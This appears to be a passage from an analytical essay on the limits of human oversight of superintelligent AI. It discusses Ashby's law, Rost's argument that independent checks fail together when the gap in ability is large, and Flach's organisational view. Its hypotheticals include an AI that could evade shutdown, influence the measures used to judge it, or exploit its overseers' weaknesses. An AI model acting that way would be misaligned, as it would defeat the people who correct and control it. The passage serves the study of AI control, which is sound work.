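Overseers who cope well on average aren't safe against such a system. They need an acceptable response to everything it can do and must know when to use each one. Sometimes they can meet this standard. For example, if the payment system rejects anything above £50 and the refund software can't alter it, no strategy will get £51 out in a single payment. It is much harder to know whether a barrier would hold against a system far more capable than the barrier's builders, and Ashby's formulas give no way to tell.

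### Governors and governed

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, approaches this problem from political theory, arguing that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that governors and governed think in roughly comparable ways. Rost's test case is an imaginary superintelligent system with a limited role in government, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions have the legal power to suspend or dissolve the system, so the people it governs are also its overseers.

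People already oversee institutions that know more than they do. Most legislators understand less about monetary policy than central bankers, but they can compare inflation with its target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. These checks work separately, so legislators can still hold a bank accountable when it explains its reasoning badly.

Rost argues that if the gap in ability were large enough, the checks would fail together, because each relies on the overseers' own ability to judge the system's performance. The system might also influence the measures people used to judge it, and people might need its help to tell whether those measures still reflected what they cared about. Like the refund shop's checkers, checks that always miss the same failures would protect people no better than a single check.

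Rost separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better interpretability tools could solve the first problem but not the second. A superintelligent system that accepts shutdown would also be accepting a constraint it could overcome. Either the system would have to value the constraint or engineers would have to make it impossible to evade, and Rost regards both problems as unsolved.

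Rost considers the objection that government by a superior intelligence was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. But Rost also calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the usual checks, so the claim that these checks fail when the gap is radical is partly true by definition. Evidence is still needed to show whether a particular AI system has created such a gap.

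The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that several human checks are always safer than one. It does not prove that oversight must fail, and Rost doesn't claim that it does. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another and confining them to areas where people can judge the results.

### Whether organisations can keep up

Flach is more hopeful in *Requisite Variety*. He accepts that many problems exceed the capacity of a single brain, but thinks that organisations of diverse people and technologies can generally provide the variety the law requires. Some organisations have more variety than they need to solve a problem, which gives them several ways to solve it. But the extra variety can also make them harder to coordinate, because their people have different values and opinions.

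His analogy is golf. A golfer's body can move in far more ways than any one shot requires, and much of the skill lies in locking out the unnecessary movements, which differ between a long drive and a putt. An organisation similarly needs lines of authority and procedures that suit each kind of problem. Flach's earlier article *Complexity* (2012) concludes that classical hierarchical control can't deal with the unanticipated variability of complex work, and suggests self-organising systems as an alternative.

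This is a good answer to anyone who treats one person's limits as the limits of human oversight. It is weaker as a forecast, because Flach offers no measurements and "generally" covers a wide range of problems. Unlike a golf course, an automated system might also adapt to exploit its overseers' weaknesses. If the technology that strengthens the overseers is also AI, it may share blind spots with the system they oversee.

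### What remains of the argument

The law does rule out one arrangement. Suppose a person without tools must respond to each case separately and keep the outcomes within stated bounds. If, after allowing for buffering, the cases require more distinct responses than the person can give in the time available, some outcomes will fall outside the bounds, however skilled or careful the person is. *The CASE Framework* reports that a standards initiative led by NIST, the US standards agency, lists the "practical impossibility of unaided real-time human oversight" among the main difficulties with AI agents. The words "unaided" and "real-time" are both important, because tools can aid a person and people can set limits before the agents start work.

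Ashby's law does not prove that oversight is impossible in general, and it leaves open whether people can oversee systems far more capable than themselves. A general proof would have to cover every possible design, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, observes that a single counterexample would refute the claim. Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields, including computer science and population ethics, and those results need separate assessment. He is right that nobody has proved that oversight is possible either.
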